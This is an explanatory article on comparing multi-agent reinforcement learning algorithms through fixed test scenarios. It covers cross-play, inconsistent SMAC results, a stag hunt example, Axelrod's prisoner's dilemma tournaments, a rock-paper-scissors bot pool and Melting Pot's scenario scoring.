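# Fixed test scenarios for comparing multi-agent algorithms trained under different conditions

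## Why multi-agent training results are hard to compare

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes part of a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent so that its total reward rises. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) extends the method to settings where several agents act at once and affect one another's rewards. Researchers have applied it to board games, card games and video games, and hope to use it for traffic signals, network routing and the management of shared resources. The agents may have a common goal, opposed goals or, in mixed-motive games, interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

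In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 published papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and counted 150 algorithms, 73.3% of which appeared only once. It is hard to tell which of these algorithms work better because an agent's training score depends partly on the agents it trained with. One response is to use fixed test scenarios, in which researchers place trained agents from any source in the same games with the same unfamiliar co-players and compare their scores.

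### Co-players as part of the environment

A single-agent video game behaves the same way for every program that plays it, so any difference between two programs' scores comes from the programs or from chance. In a multi-agent game, the other players also move, block, help and use up resources, which makes them part of each agent's environment. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite on this observation in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. A change in one agent's policy changes the environment of all the others, and a policy that works well against one set of co-players can be useless against another.

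Let R(π, σ) be the average reward of an agent with policy π when its co-players follow policy σ. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself or with agents from the same training run, and its training score is R(π, π). If one laboratory reports a self-play score for policy π₁ and another reports one for π₂, the scores are R(π₁, π₁) and R(π₂, π₂), which differ in both the agent's policy and its co-players' policy. Neither score measures R(π₁, π₂), the reward of the first agent when it plays with the second, or the reward of either agent when it plays with unfamiliar agents.

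Training makes comparison even harder because the co-players are usually learning too. Each agent's environment therefore changes while the agent tries to adapt to it, a problem called non-stationarity. Agents that learn together can also develop habits that suit only each other. For example, two robots trained together may both keep to the right in a narrow corridor, while another pair keeps to the left. Each pair scores perfectly, but a robot from one pair will collide with a robot from the other. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who look only at training scores may mistake this kind of mutual overfitting for progress.

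Researchers can expose such habits through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs or different algorithms. In a grid of the results, the diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere suggest that agents rely on conventions that outside partners don't share. Researchers must still choose which agents to include, and the comparison is unfair if some of them resemble one competitor's training partners more than another's.

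The older field of ad hoc teamwork aims to build agents that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates they have never met, without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. Two terms recur in tests of this ability. Held-out co-players are those that the designers keep away from the agents until the test. In a zero-shot test, the agents get no further training on the new situation, although they may still react to what they see during play.

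### Training conditions that cannot be matched

Multi-agent algorithms often differ from one another in their training conditions, so researchers cannot always make results comparable by training every algorithm under identical conditions.

Self-play is one such training condition, best known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A self-play agent needs no outside partners, but it encounters only the behaviour that its own population produces.

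Other methods change the reward. In a cooperative game, the designers may give every agent the team's total reward, which doesn't show how much each agent contributed. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, value decomposition, in which a central component splits the joint signal into a share for each agent. An algorithm called VDN treats the team's value as the sum of the individual agents' values. Its successor, QMIX, combines them through a small neural network whose weights must be positive, so that increasing one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Agents that learn from the team's total pursue a different goal from agents that learn from their own rewards, even in the same game.

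Algorithms also differ in what information they use during training. An independent learner has only its own observations. In MADDPG, a widely used method from 2017, each agent has a second network, the critic, which judges how good the agent's choices are and guides its learning. The critic receives the actions of all the other agents, but it is used only in training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, needs different information. A LOLA agent calculates how its current behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step, so it must know or estimate the opponent's learning rule.

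The gap widens with agents whose knowledge comes from outside the game. Some learn from recorded human play. For a simple foraging game, *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, supplies 1,299 games from 180 human participants, and its developers used such data to train human-like agents. Others run on a language model. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares language models with reinforcement-learning agents trained for 100 million and 1 billion steps in the game. There is no way to convert those steps into an equivalent amount of pretraining on a large body of text. The extreme case is an agent that a programmer wrote by hand, such as a foraging bot that always walks to the nearest food or one that waits for its partner. Such an agent has no training, and all its competence comes from the programmer.

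Removing these differences would also remove what researchers want to compare. Taking the critic out of MADDPG, or the language model out of a language-model agent, produces a different algorithm. Agapiou and colleagues therefore say that "anything goes" in training, provided that nobody trains on the test set. They use one broad category for every process that takes a game and returns a population of agents able to act in it together.

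### Inconsistent comparisons in the published record

Published comparisons have been unreliable even among algorithms of similar kinds. Much of the evidence concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a collection of small battles in which a team of learning agents fights a group of enemy units. Gorsane and colleagues looked up every score for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their sample, and found large disagreements between papers on the same map. For one map, differences in game version and training length explained part of the spread, but the scores still differed when they held constant both of these and every other detail that the papers mentioned.

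Gorsane and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of maps can change a ranking. The designers of SMAC had released their raw results for four algorithms on 14 maps, and a reanalysis of all 14 confirmed their claim that QMIX was the best. From the same results, Gorsane and colleagues then kept only six maps, a typical number for the field, with two easy, two medium and two hard. On those six, QMIX no longer outperformed VDN, and VDN learned faster.

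Readers could seldom check for such effects. Of the 75 papers, 26 did not report how much results varied between runs, 39 had no public code, and only one used a statistical test. Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis on 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX scores still varied widely, except on maps that had become too easy to show differences between newer algorithms.

Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, found similar inconsistencies in offline learning, where agents learn from recorded games without playing any. They examined five papers from leading venues, all of which compared a new method with a baseline called some variant of "multi-agent CQL". The algorithms behind that name differed markedly. When Formanek and colleagues tested two plausible versions, each did better than the other on a different map. No SMAC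 map appeared in all five papers. Formanek and colleagues also trained their own simple baselines and matched or beat the best published result on 35 of the 47 original datasets. They used the published results for the rival methods and did not rerun the code, much of which was missing or broken. Their result is therefore better evidence that earlier papers had weak baselines than that the newer methods have no merit.

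More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the subject, calls multi-agent evaluation "fragile" and warns that a method can look strong because of one map, one reward setting or one random seed. *JaxAHT* reports that researchers in ad hoc teamwork have tended to build their own test teammates without checking much how varied they are, which makes results from different publications hard to compare. Its own benchmark tunes each algorithm afresh and controls the amount of training. No algorithm did best on every task, and two older methods did surprisingly well against newer ones designed to fix their weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing power less strictly.

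These findings mix two problems. The first is poor practice, such as missing details, shifting map selections and mislabelled baselines, and a good reporting standard could fix most of it. Gorsane and colleagues propose one, with ten independent training runs, 32 evaluation games after every 10,000 steps and a final test of 320 games. The second problem is that their final test uses the best joint policy found in training, so each agent still plays with the teammates it trained with. In the notation above, the protocol carefully measures R(π, π), but even if followed perfectly, it would not show how each agent behaves with unfamiliar teammates.

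### A worked example: the stag hunt

The stag hunt, a very small game, shows the dependence on partners without any noise. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters who want a deer must all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run after a passing hare. In the book that grew out of this address, Skyrms specifies that a hunter's chance of getting a hare does not depend on what the others do, that nobody can catch a deer alone, and that a deer is worth much more than a hare.

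In a two-player stag hunt, suppose hunting stag scores 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always scores 3. Algorithm A produces agents that always hunt stag, and algorithm B produces agents that always hunt hare. In self-play, A's agents score 4 each and B's score 3, so a table of training results would put A ahead.

A and B could even be the same learning method trained under two conditions. Suppose that early in training the partner still acts at random and hunts stag half the time. An agent that learns from its own reward can expect 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it drifts towards hare and becomes B. If the designers instead give both players the sum of their rewards, each player receives 8 when both hunt stag, 3 when only one does, and 6 when both hunt hare. With the same random partner, stag now yields 5.5 on average and hare 4.5, so the agent drifts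 towards stag and becomes A.

Next, both agents play the same test partners, a share p of whom hunt stag. A's average reward is 4p and B's is 3 whatever p is, so A scores higher when more than 75% of the partners hunt stag. The last column below adds an imaginary agent that recognises each partner's type and gives the best response to it, the action that earns the most against that partner.

| Share of test partners hunting stag | A (always stag) | B (always hare) | Best response to each partner |
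|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When half the partners hunt stag, B beats A by 3 to 2. Unlike the self-play scores of 4 for A and 3 for B, these scores are directly comparable. Both algorithms met the same partners in the same proportions, so the difference in reward comes from the agents. A's self-play score depended heavily on a partner that always hunted stag, which could not be seen from the score alone.

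But the test's designers decided the winner when they set p. B wins at 50%, A wins at 80%, and no value is neutral. The ranking applies to another setting only to the extent that the partners there are similar. Single-agent research has a milder version of this problem. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that researchers often test on different subsets of a standard set of games, and that the choice of subset can change rankings dramatically. A win also may not indicate cooperation. In the table, B wins at 50% without ever cooperating, and it earns less than the 3.5 that an agent able to tell the partners apart would earn.

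### What a common test requires and what it leaves unequal

A comparison is valid only if all agents play the same game through the same interface, with the same observations and available actions, and small differences matter. Formanek and colleagues found one paper whose version of a robot-control task let every agent observe the whole environment, whereas the standard version shows each agent only part of it. Some datasets in their sample had the same map name but were incompatible. An agent may learn from privileged information during training, through a critic that sees everything, but if its policy has come to rely on information that the test does not provide, it will do badly, and the low score is fair.

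The agents must also have had no contact with the test partners. If A could train against the half-and-half pool, it would learn to hunt hare there, and its score would reflect knowledge of the pool more than skill with strangers. Contact can also be indirect. A team that trains a hundred versions and submits the one with the best test score has fitted its agent to the test partners, even if no version trained with them. *JaxAHT* guards against this by using a third group of teammates, separate from the training and test partners, to choose each algorithm's settings.

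Finally, results are comparable only if everyone uses the same measure. In the stag hunt with half the partners hunting stag, B leads by 3 to 2 on the agent's own reward. On the pair's total reward, A would lead by 5.5 to 4.5, even with the same agents, partners and moves. Reporting rules have a similar effect in practice. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) point out in *Rollout Cards* that the same behaviour can receive different scores when evaluations select different parts of a record. They examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported, next to its headline scores, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped.

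A test that meets all these conditions still leaves much unequal. The most obvious difference is computing power, which can reverse a result. In one experiment by Formanek and colleagues, a variant of QMIX did better than plain imitation of the recorded games after 25,000 training steps but worse after 50,000. Tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, matters about as much. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that better settings alone raised cooperative performance by 52.60%, a gain that a reader could credit to a new algorithm. Prior knowledge cannot be equalised at all when language models, human records and hand-written rules are used in the same contest.

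The test therefore ranks the combined effect of each agent's learning rule, computing budget, tuning effort, data and builders' skill. That may be enough for someone choosing an agent to deploy. A researcher who wants to know why one agent won needs an experiment that changes a single component and keeps everything else the same. Only 33 of the 75 papers in the review by Gorsane and colleagues included such an experiment.

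*JaxAHT* compares a standard learning method, PPO, with two extensions of it that build an internal model of the teammate, using the same training partners and the same budget for all three. Its developers fixed the number of training steps and tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each task. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which partners take complementary roles, the more elaborate extension clearly helped. In the foraging game neither extension made much difference, and in a reduced version of the card game Hanabi both did markedly worse than plain PPO. The developers attribute these differences to the role structure of the games, which is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

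## Tournament strategies as a fixed set of opponents

A round-robin tournament can compare strategies of any origin, because an entry only needs to be able to play the game. Every entry plays every other, and the highest average score wins. The best-known example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament between programs written mostly by game theorists, and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second, larger round. Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives the score tables for both.

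In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many times, each player can react to what the other has done, which gives both a reason to cooperate.

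### Axelrod's two rounds

The first round had 14 entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and the programs were 4 to 77 lines long. Axelrod added a program called RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Each program played every other program, including RANDOM, and a copy of itself in games of 200 moves, and he ran the tournament five times. A player would earn 600 points in a game if both sides always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

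TIT FOR TAT, a 4-line program by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average score of 504.5. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4, and RANDOM came last with 276.3. The top eight entries never defected first, except sometimes in the last moves of a game, and all scored above 470. The best of the other entries scored 401.

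TIT FOR TAT did not outscore its opponents in individual games. Against JOSS, a near-copy that defected without provocation 10% of the time, it averaged 225 points to JOSS's 230. One defection by JOSS set off a chain of retaliation that left both with low scores. TIT FOR TAT won the tournament because it scored nearly 600 points with nine of the other entries, and because its rivals scored badly against opponents with which it scored well.

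Entrants to the second round received a detailed analysis of the first. Axelrod got 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old computer hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. He hid the length of the games so nobody could plan a defection for the last move. Each pair played five games averaging 151 moves, a length at which full cooperation earned 453 points. Rapoport submitted TIT FOR TAT again and won again with 434.7 points, less than a point ahead of Danny Champion's program.

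### Strategies that would have won in another field

Axelrod found at least three programs that would have won the first round if anyone had entered them. One was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row and would have averaged 532 points. He had sent it to all the entrants as a sample submission. Another was LOOK AHEAD, the winner of a preliminary tournament, which would have averaged 520.

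The third was a small revision of DOWNING, one of the entries. DOWNING estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then picked the more profitable choice. It initially assumed that the other player would not respond to its behaviour, so it defected on its first two moves, provoked retaliation and finished tenth. With a more optimistic initial assumption, it would have averaged 542, the best score of all.

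These programs did poorly in the second round. TIT FOR TWO TATS came 24th, and two entries based on the revised DOWNING finished in the bottom half. Part of the reason was an entry called TESTER, which defects on the first move to see whether the other player retaliates. If the other player does, TESTER cooperates once and plays TIT FOR TAT from then on. Otherwise it soon begins to defect on every other move. TIT FOR TWO TATS never punishes TESTER, because TESTER never defects twice in a row. TESTER came only 46th, but it lowered the scores of the most forgiving entries.

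Axelrod also examined how much TIT FOR TAT's second win depended on which other programs were entered. He found that a program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in overall scores, so the 63 programs were much less varied than their number suggests. He then recalculated the results six times, each time giving five times the weight to one of the five groups that these entries represented, or to the variation they left unexplained. TIT FOR TAT won five of the recalculated tournaments and lost the other to a program that had finished 49th in the actual one.

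Axelrod called the result very robust, but all six tournaments reused the same entries, written by people who had read that cooperation and forgiveness scored well. Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the surviving code of the second-round programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). TIT FOR TAT won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original, won 31%. It plays much like TIT FOR TAT but can break out of a run of mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or very hostile. On average the programs cooperated on 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues conclude that the field was especially favourable to TIT FOR TAT.

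They then added 209 strategies from a modern software library, none of which had been in the original tournament. Strategies tuned by automated training took most of the top places. The best original entry, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

Random errors also changed the rankings. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves in the original field, Borufsen's program came tenth and TIT FOR TAT finished below it. Axelrod had earlier given each move a 1% chance of being misread by the other player in a test with the first-round programs, and TIT FOR TAT still came first. The two tests differ slightly in the kind of error and in the field. Knight and colleagues add that a test with errors is not entirely fair to the original entries, since many entrants would have written different programs if they had known that moves could go wrong.

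### Round-robin scores and scores against a frozen pool

In a round robin, the entries are both the competitors and the test. With n programs, and M(i, j) for the points that program i earns against program j, the score of program i is

score(i) = [M(i, 1) + M(i, 2) + … + M(i, n)] / n.

A new program adds one term to every program's total, so it can reverse the order of two programs that haven't changed, even if it finishes last.

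In the first-round table, TIT FOR TAT earned 7,568 points over its 15 pairings and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 7,507, a difference of 61. Against RANDOM, however, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 573 points and TIT FOR TAT only 441. A second copy of RANDOM in the field would have put Tideman and Chieruzzi's program first, with an average of about 505 points per pairing to TIT FOR TAT's 501.

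Removing an entry can have the same effect. The table below shows the averages of three programs after one also-ran has been taken out.

| Field | TIT FOR TAT | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Nydegger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 programs | 504.5 | 500.5 | 485.9 |
| Without GRAASKAMP (ninth) | 497.9 | 514.1 | 489.6 |
| Without DOWNING (tenth) | 497.9 | 493.3 | 509.3 |

Each of the three programs comes first in one of the rows. Knight and colleagues added the 209 library strategies to the second-round field one at a time. None of the added strategies won, but in 32 cases another original entry replaced TIT FOR TAT in first place.

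With a frozen pool, the designers choose a set P of opponents once, and each agent's score is its average reward against the members of P. The score doesn't depend on the other competitors, so it stays the same (apart from chance) however many are tested later. Scores from different years and laboratories can then go in one table. The agents never meet each other, though, so the table doesn't show which of two would win a direct match. The ranking also still depends on the choice of pool, as it did in the stag hunt, but the pool no longer changes with each new entry.

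A fixed set of opponents is useful only if its code survives. The programs from Axelrod's first round are lost. Those from the second survive, but the final version of the program that ran the tournament is lost. Knight and colleagues found an error in the surviving code of Champion's entry, and when they corrected it, the entry fell from second place to twelfth. They could not establish whether the error had affected the original result.

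### Old tournament bots as a test for learning agents

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests agents against a fixed pool of 43 bots from two programming competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. The organiser supplied 18 seed bots, most of them simple, and the other 25 were competition entries. The pool is part of OpenSpiel, a public software library. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and each throw scores 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

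In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses each throw at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. To do better, it must find a pattern in the opponent's throws, but responding to that pattern may make its own throws predictable.

The bots differ greatly in skill. One always plays rock, another takes its throws from the digits of pi, and a third plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw, some by searching the match so far for a similar sequence. For each prediction, it also allows for the possibility that the opponent is predicting its throws. It then uses whichever approach would have scored the most so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, extends this method with better pattern matching.

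### Why the benchmark needs two measures

The first measure is population return, an agent's average score per match against a bot drawn at random from the pool. The second is within-population exploitability, the largest amount that any of the 43 bots wins from the agent. Lanctot and colleagues mostly use this in place of full exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent would win, because finding that opponent can take too much computation. Subtracting within-population exploitability from population return gives a combined score.

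Suppose a pool contains nine weak bots, each with a favourite throw, and one strong bot. A greedy agent always plays the throw that beats its opponent's most frequent throw so far. It wins 400 points from each weak bot but loses 900 to the strong bot, which predicts its throws. A careful agent, which mixes in random throws, wins only 200 points from each weak bot but loses only 10 to the strong one.

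| Agent | Against each weak bot | Against the strong bot | Average return | Largest loss to one bot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +400 | −900 | 270 | 900 | −630 |
| Careful | +200 | −10 | 179 | 10 | 169 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average return alone would rank the greedy agent first and hide that one opponent can beat it almost every time. The problem is worse in a pool of 43, where losing all 1,000 throws to a single bot lowers the average by only 23 points. Exploitability alone would rank the random agent first, even though it never takes advantage of opponents' mistakes. The combined score weights the two measures equally, but Lanctot and colleagues note that other settings may call for different weights.

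The pool can also miss weaknesses. To test this, researchers trained eight learning agents against each bot separately and recorded the most points any of them won against it. These maximums averaged 420 points, while the most successful bot in the pool won 316 on average. An agent may therefore look safer than it is because no bot in the pool uses the right counter-strategy.

### Results for learning agents and a language model

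Lanctot and colleagues tested agents with very different training histories. In the table, the largest loss is the within-population exploitability.

| Agent | Average return | Largest loss to one bot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder (bot) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained against the pool and a copy | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
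| Best online-learning agent | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| IMPALA, trained against a copy | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Random throws | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| DQN, trained against a copy | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |

The random player's loss of 9.3 is mostly a measurement effect, because every bot's average result against it is noisy and the measure uses the highest of 43 such averages.

Standard reinforcement-learning agents that trained against copies of themselves did little better than random play, and some did far worse. Lanctot and colleagues incorrectly give 8.10 as the combined score for Q-learning with a memory of ten throws. Its return was −0.52 and its exploitability 8.62, so by their definition, return minus exploitability, the score should be −9.14.

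IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method built for large-scale training, earned about 220 points per match after training against the 43 bots, but only 16 after training against a copy of itself. PopRL extends IMPALA by adding a second learner as an occasional opponent, which discourages exploitable habits, and by training the network to identify the bot it is facing.

However, PopRL was trained and tested against the same bots, so its score of 247 is not a held-out result. To measure the effect of this overlap, Lanctot and colleagues trained IMPALA against 33 of the bots and tested it on the other ten, using 50 different splits. Its return fell from about 220 to between 120 and 130. Training it to identify its opponents added 11 to 16 points. IMPALA therefore earned less against unseen bots than the language model and the best online learner, neither of which had trained against any of the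 bots.

The language model was Chinchilla, from 2022, with no additional training. Before each throw, it received a plain description of the task and the history of the match, and predicted the opponent's next throw. The agent then played the throw that beats the prediction. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 155.2, far above the −212.9 of the version with 400 million. These figures are a baseline for a simple prompt and an old model, and don't indicate how well current models would do.

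### Adaptation within a match

An agent's behaviour can change during a match even if its policy is fixed, because the policy may respond to everything that has happened so far. No single throw or fixed sequence gets a high return against 43 bots with different habits, so a high average return shows that the agent detects at least some of those habits and responds to them within 1,000 throws.

Some of what an agent learns about one set of bots applies to others. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the throws of 30 bots from recent play. It was right 69.1% of the time in games between those bots and 55.7% of the time in games between the other 13. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The bots evidently share some patterns, so an agent could adapt to an unfamiliar one.

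The online-learning agents show that adapting to an opponent can make an agent easier to exploit. They learn during the match by tracking how much better each throw would have done so far and shifting towards the better ones. One such algorithm, RM+, earned 60 points per match when it ignored the order of past throws, and its largest loss to any bot was 26. When it learned a separate response to each combination of the two players' last throws, its return rose to 170, but its largest loss rose to 64. Using the last two rounds raised the return only to 174 and the largest loss to 122.

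Lanctot and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by using the previous round differently. They gave RM+ six simple rules to choose among, such as repeating the opponent's last throw or playing what beats it. Its return was 158 and its largest loss was under 18. Average return alone would rank this version below the other two that use past throws, although it is much harder to exploit.

### Why a zero-sum game cannot test cooperation

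Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so the players can't raise their combined score and gain nothing from trust or forgiveness. A high score shows skill at predicting opponents and being hard to predict. An agent could use the same skill to coordinate with a partner or to take advantage of one, and the benchmark gives no evidence about which it would do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair's total ranges from 2 points per move when both defect to 6 when both cooperate. The scoring rule must reward each player's own total. Axelrod points out that if players tried to maximise their lead over the opponent, the game would become zero-sum and constant defection would be the best strategy. TIT FOR TAT would then be a poor entry, since it does not outscore its opponents.

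Lanctot and colleagues don't offer their benchmark as a general method for comparing multi-agent algorithms. Using the approach in another game would require a new set of hand-written bots and perhaps new measures. They think it might benefit other games, including two cooperative ones, Hanabi and Overcooked, where researchers have relied on self-play scores or one-time trials with people.

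## How Melting Pot builds its test scenarios

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in July 2021, uses frozen pools of players in many games. The rock-paper-scissors benchmark also has a frozen pool, but its game leaves no room for cooperation, whereas Melting Pot includes games in which players can help, exploit or punish one another. Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the game world without its players, meaning the map, the objects, the rules and the rewards. The background population is a set of co-players, called bots, that the designers supply. Researchers train their agents in the substrate and then test them in scenarios, where bots take some of the places and the agents under test, called the focal population, take the rest.

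### From a game to a score

Each test starts with a substrate M for N players. An agent usually sees only a small part of the map, in an image of 88 by 88 pixels that shows more of what is ahead of it than behind it. It has to discover the rules by playing. Each player receives its own reward. An episode, which is one complete game, normally lasts 1,000 steps.

A population learning algorithm F may use M without limit, and it returns a population f, a probability distribution over policies. In their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained N agents together in each substrate, and f picked each agent with equal probability. Observations and actions can differ between substrates, so F must produce a separate population for each one.

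For each scenario, the designers have fixed a background population g and a list c = (c₁, …, c_N). The entry cᵢ is 1 if place i belongs to a focal player and 0 if it belongs to a bot. Before an episode, the test software fills each focal place with an independent draw from f and each of the other places with an independent draw from g. The players then play without any further training. The score is the focal per-capita return:

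R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ(π | M)]

Here m is the number of focal places, and the sum runs over all N places. Rᵢ(π | M) is player i's expected total reward in an episode of M when the players follow the policies π = (π₁, …, π_N). E is the average over the random draws, where πᵢ comes from f if cᵢ is 1 and from g if cᵢ is 0. Multiplying by cᵢ removes the bots' rewards.

Suppose three focal players collect 200, 150 and 100 apples in an episode, and four bots collect 10 each. The focal per-capita return is 150, which is the average for the three focal players and doesn't include the bots' apples.

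M, c and g are the same for every competitor, and F does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. So two algorithms that return the same f get the same score, whether f came from a year of training or a programmer wrote it in an afternoon. Agapiou and colleagues can therefore allow "anything goes" in training, which leaves researchers free to be inventive.

In a scenario with six focal players and one bot, five of each focal player's six co-players come from its own population. The score therefore depends partly on how well the agents play with one another, and two algorithms tested in the same scenario have partly different co-players. Only a scenario with a single focal player gives every algorithm the same co-players. In all other scenarios, the fair comparison is between whole populations rather than individual agents.

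### What the average leaves out

Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal average partly because other measures fail in some of the games. The total reward of all players, for example, is always zero in a zero-sum game, whoever wins.

But an average doesn't show how the focal players share their reward. In a substrate called Commons Harvest: Closed, apples grow in rooms with a single entrance, so one player can keep everyone else out of a room. If two agents hold the rooms and the others get nothing, the population scores the same as one that collects as many apples and shares them equally. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that the score would not reward agents for learning to take turns, and add that they have never seen agents learn this spontaneously.

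Two secondary measures cover the effect on the bots. One is the bots' own average return, which falls if the focal players gain at their expense. The other measures how evenly the bots' rewards are spread:

Q = 1 − [Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|] / [2k × Σᵢ rᵢ]

Here k is the number of bots and rᵢ is the return of bot i, with negative returns counted as zero. Q is 1 when all the bots have the same return. When only one bot has a positive return, the formula gives 1/k, or 0.25 with four bots, although Leibo and colleagues state that Q is 0 in that case.

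### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

Leibo and colleagues explain their choice of scenarios with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to drive safely in both cases, among human drivers and other companies' cars that weren't part of their training.

In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the bots. These scenarios mostly test whether a population's way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar bots join. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, who often have to notice the existing conventions and follow them.

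Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing substrate, has both visitor and resident scenarios. Sixteen players can replant berries in any of three colours, and berries of a colour ripen faster the more of that colour there is on the map. A berry of a player's favourite colour is worth 2 points and any other berry 1 point. In one visitor scenario of version 2.0, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. Planting red would only slow the harvest for everybody, so the visitors do better to accept green. In a resident scenario, two bots that may plant against the local convention join fourteen focal players. The focal players should use their zapping beam, which freezes or removes a player for a while, to stop the bots from planting too much.

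Some scenarios fall between these modes, with four focal players and four bots, for example.

In universalization mode, the software draws one policy from f and gives a copy to every player, so there are no bots. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. A stubborn agent may do well among agents that give way, but badly among its own copies. Because this mode needs no background population, anyone could train on it, in which case it would not test generalization. Leibo and colleagues kept it because it helps diagnose failures.

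When Google DeepMind (2021) announced the suite, the stated aims were to perform well across social situations, interact effectively with strangers, and pass a universalization test. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, the project's package page, now lists only the first two. Agapiou and colleagues describe only resident and visitor modes for version 2.0.

### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

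The independent draws put some successful teams at a disadvantage. In the seven-player substrate Clean Up, for example, players eat apples for reward, but the apples stop growing unless someone keeps a river clean. If an algorithm trains seven agents together, and two learn always to clean while the other five learn always to eat, then every training episode has exactly two cleaners and the team does well.

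When this population fills the four focal places in a scenario with three bots that never clean, each focal place has a 2 in 7 chance of getting a cleaner, independently of the others. About 26% of episodes, or (5/7)⁴, have no cleaner and another 42% have only one, so the team gets the two or more cleaners it needs in just 32% of episodes. The result would be worse in universalization mode. In 71% of episodes, all seven players would be eaters and the river would be filthy. In the rest, all seven would be cleaners who never eat.

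Agents avoid this problem if they can do either job and look at the river before choosing. Leibo and colleagues intended the penalty. They want generalists that divide the work during play in response to what the others do, and they expect a robust population to contain plenty of redundancy. In the experiments for version 2.0, an agent filled at most one place in each training episode but could fill several at once in a test.

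The penalty makes sense for a car maker, who can't choose which cars will meet at a junction, but less sense for a warehouse operator who deploys the whole team and can assign some robots to lift and others to carry. A low score for a specialised population may therefore reflect the rule for filling places rather than an inability to cooperate.

The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players have the same kinds of observation and action. Version 2.0 allows some specialization by giving each place in a game a role, which can change what its player sees and can do. An algorithm now returns a distribution of policies for each role, and the software fills each focal place from the distribution for its role. In a game about choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, for example, the roles are Bach fan and Stravinsky fan, and an algorithm can train different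 agents for each.

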